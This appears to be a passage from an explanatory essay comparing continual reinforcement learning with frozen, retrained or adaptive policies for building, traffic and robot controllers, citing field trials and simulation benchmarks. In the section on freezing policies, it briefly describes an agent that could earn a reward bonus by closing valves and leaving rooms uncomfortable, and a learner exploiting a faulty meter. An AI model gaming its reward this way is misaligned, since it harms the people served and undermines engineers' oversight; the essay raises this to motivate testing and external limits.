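Heating and cooling controllers act every few minutes, so even a modest number of samples can take days to collect. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found only four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days. The one closest to Q-learning, in a test room in Leuven in 2016, used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits Q-values to stored transitions. It learned from 15 days of interaction before a three-day test. A test in Tennessee used a DQN that researchers had trained in a simulator.

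Mulayim and colleagues ran their own agent for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. It learned a model of the house from past data and kept adapting during the test. It used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant temperature setting, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model that engineers fitted beforehand, saved 18.1%. The intervals overlap so much that neither method clearly saved more. The learning agent kept the house cooler, especially while it was first adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. They reported none under model predictive control, which kept the house acceptably comfortable.

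Such tests remain unusual. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier systems, and most of the deployed ones ran frozen policies. The paper's own agent suggests adjustments to a hotel's cooling valves every five minutes and learns each night, but so far it has run only in shadow mode, where its suggestions are recorded but not carried out.

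The largest road trial covers 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained in a simulator to set speed limits at 67 points. In the first six months, they made about 35 million decisions. Preliminary figures show 26% fewer crashes relative to traffic. The system also responded to unusual congestion with 75% less delay. This figure measures how soon the speed limits react, not how soon an agent relearns, since a policy trained in advance can react quickly to any condition that its inputs reveal.

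There is less field evidence for traffic lights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay with reinforcement learning than with well-tuned conventional signals, but in a simulation of one junction. It also notes that researchers have not tested trained policies enough under varying traffic.

### The argument for never stopping

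Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent can't reach an optimal policy, because the world is too complex for its memory, data, time or computing power.
2. After deployment, the agent still receives a reward signal that it can trust.
3. The agent will meet conditions that its training did not cover.
4. If no policy within reach is optimal, the best agent keeps using the reward signal to improve.

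They acknowledge that the first premise has exceptions. A checkers program that has solved the game gains nothing from more learning. But the premise is easy to accept for a controller in a building or a city.

They support the third premise with four sources of change. The agent's own actions can alter the environment, as when Lyft moves a driver across town. The environment can change for other reasons, as when seasons change or parts wear out. People can change the goal, for example after a new regulation. And the agent can meet situations that are new to it.

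The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on the definition by Abel and colleagues, which concerns the best agents available. Even if a better learner exists, a particular Q-learning agent with a particular step size can do worse than a frozen policy. In the discrete lander simulation, for example, the DQN that kept learning did much worse than the one that had stopped early. An operator has to compare the specific learner and frozen policy they have.

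Besides Lyft, their main commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and learns by policy gradient, not Q-learning. Its developers release an updated version every one and a half to two hours, and each version handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. An updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Each version stays fixed until the next release, so this is also an example of very frequent retraining.

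Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to do it, but object to people making that decision for it. They advise operators to consider continual learning if the system still receives rewards, its performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Under this advice, many controllers could stay frozen.

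### The argument for freezing the policy

An operator can test a frozen policy and know that the tested policy is the one in use. Suppose a controller must fail on fewer than one decision in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 30,000 independent decisions without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one decision a minute, the test takes about three weeks. If the agent updates its values after every decision, it will have made 30,000 updates by the end of the test, and the result won't strictly apply to the policy it has by then.

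Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy can become unsafe as the world changes, even if it once passed a test. That is right, but it is as much a reason to retest the policy regularly as to let it keep learning.

The reward signal can also fail. Suppose a cooling controller's reward falls with energy use, and its energy meter gets stuck at zero. A learning agent will then treat cooling as if it used no energy and open the valves further. A frozen policy that doesn't use the meter as an input will behave as before. Even with a working meter, the reward can be flawed. Ali and colleagues dropped a low-energy bonus from their reward because an agent could earn it by closing the valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable. An engineer who finds such a flaw before release can correct the reward and retrain, but an agent that keeps learning after release may exploit the flaw before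 the engineer finds it. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to trustworthy rewards and acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt what the agent learns.

Exploration on live equipment also loses reward. With ε = 0.1, the charger robot lost 2.5% of its possible reward this way. Suppose wear makes a frozen policy lose a further 0.1% of its reward each day. If the operator retrains it every 30 days, it loses 1.5% on average, which is less than the learner loses from exploration alone. With ε = 0.01, the exploration loss falls to 0.25%, and the operator would have to retrain more often than every five days to lose less than that. Abrupt changes favour the learner more strongly. After a sudden fault, monthly retraining leaves the wrong policy in place for 15 days on average, unless a change detector triggers retraining sooner.

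Retraining also needs good data. Ali and colleagues first trained their agent in a simulator built from the hotel's records. The old controller had opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so for some units the simulator linked open valves to heat instead of cooling. They dropped the simulator and trained the agent on recorded transitions instead. The agent now trains each night on the day's data and older records, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy's actions. A separate program then scores the new policy on days not used in training. If the policy passes, the system starts using it, and an operator can restore the old one by copying a file.

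This arrangement separates learning from control. It delays adaptation by up to a day, but nobody has to trust a policy that has just changed. For a building whose conditions shift over weeks, that seems better than updating after every action. It would be useless for a robot that loses a leg and has to adapt immediately. The shadow trial can't show that the hotel agent saves energy or keeps guests comfortable, because the building has never carried out the agent's suggestions.

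### Do safety and adaptation conflict?

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A two-legged "cheetah" robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit while the researchers removed or restored a leg every million steps. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and each task lasted two million steps.

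All the methods use policy gradients, so none is a form of Q-learning. PPO ignores the safety rules. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits expected violations at each policy update, and CPPO-PID automatically adjusts the penalty for violations. Safe EWC, the researchers' method, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks.

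| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

The cheetah's lower reward under the safe methods is expected because it earns reward for speed and the rule limits speed. The arm's results are more informative. It can in principle complete each task without touching the mug, but the two methods that protected the mug best completed almost no tasks.

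An agent can lose safe behaviour while relearning something else. The CPO agent's violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose again when the button task came back later.

These results show that current methods trade safety against performance, but they don't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. The tests are also easier in some respects than controlling a real plant. The agents received a signal when a task had changed, and they only had to keep a safety penalty low on average. A rule such as "never exceed this pressure" allows no violations, even during relearning.

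Ali and colleagues keep their safety limits outside the learning agent, where bad training can't change them. A fixed program lets each valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, whatever the policy outputs. This also slows correct responses, since a valve needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. Limits that engineers chose for earlier conditions may also be wrong after the environment changes.

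### Preparing for change in advance

An operator can avoid much of the delay by training the controller for changes before they happen. In domain randomisation, engineers train a policy in a simulator that varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. The policy has to work across the whole range, and its weights stay fixed after deployment.

Suppose the delivery robot can safely drive at up to 2 metres per second on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one. If it can't tell the floors apart, a single policy that is safe on both has to limit it to 1 everywhere. The robot then needs no time to adapt when somebody mops the floor, but on dry floors it drives at half the speed it safely could.

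A policy with a memory can do better, because its recent history makes a hidden change partly observable. It can detect from its last few movements that the wheels are slipping, infer that the floor is wet, and slow down. If this takes ten readings, at 20 readings a second, the policy adapts in half a second. Its weights don't change, because it learned during training how to respond to each condition.

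Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, made this approach well known. In training, the policy receives a short numerical code that summarises the simulator's true settings, and a second network learns to estimate that code from recent states and actions. On the real robot, the policy receives the estimate instead of the true code and adjusts as the estimate changes. *DexFormer* (2026) describes later versions for two-legged robots, arms and hands. Its own policy controls robot hands of different shapes and infers each hand's properties directly from the recent history, without a separate estimating network.

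*LocoFormer* (2025) gives some of the clearest adaptation times for real robots. Its policy trained on many simulated bodies and remembers earlier attempts as well as the current one. After researchers turned a four-legged robot into a three-legged one, it tipped forward at first but could walk after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off the lower parts of its legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it switched to larger swings at the thigh. The model car needed 8 minutes to adapt to its socks, at least 60 times as long, but this isn't a fair comparison because the robots and changes were very different and LocoFormer had done its learning beforehand, in simulation.

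The policy coped with a three-legged robot even though none of the simulated bodies had three legs, so such a policy can sometimes work outside its training range. But we can't tell from a few individual demonstrations how often it would fail. When the robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors, it walked stably only on its third attempt, so this kind of adaptation would not help a machine that can't survive its first failure.

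Other successors have been tested more narrowly. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates an explicit description of the robot's body from a short history, but its experiments varied only joint range and trunk mass on one type of robot.

If engineers trained the delivery robot on floors with friction between 0.3 and 1, it is not guaranteed to behave sensibly on ice at 0.05. The policy may treat the ice like the most slippery floor in its training and still drive too fast. It also cannot detect from a history of wheel slip that the dock has moved or that its reward has fallen. To adapt to those changes, the policy would need to receive rewards or a description of the goal, and its training would have to include such changes.

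Behdin and colleagues therefore regard advance preparation as a useful addition to continual learning, not a substitute for it. They also leave open whether a policy with a limited memory can explore and assign credit well enough to count as a continual learner. In a machine that must make few mistakes, a policy with memory can respond within seconds to conditions like those it trained on, which gives the operator time to collect data, then retrain and test a replacement for other conditions.
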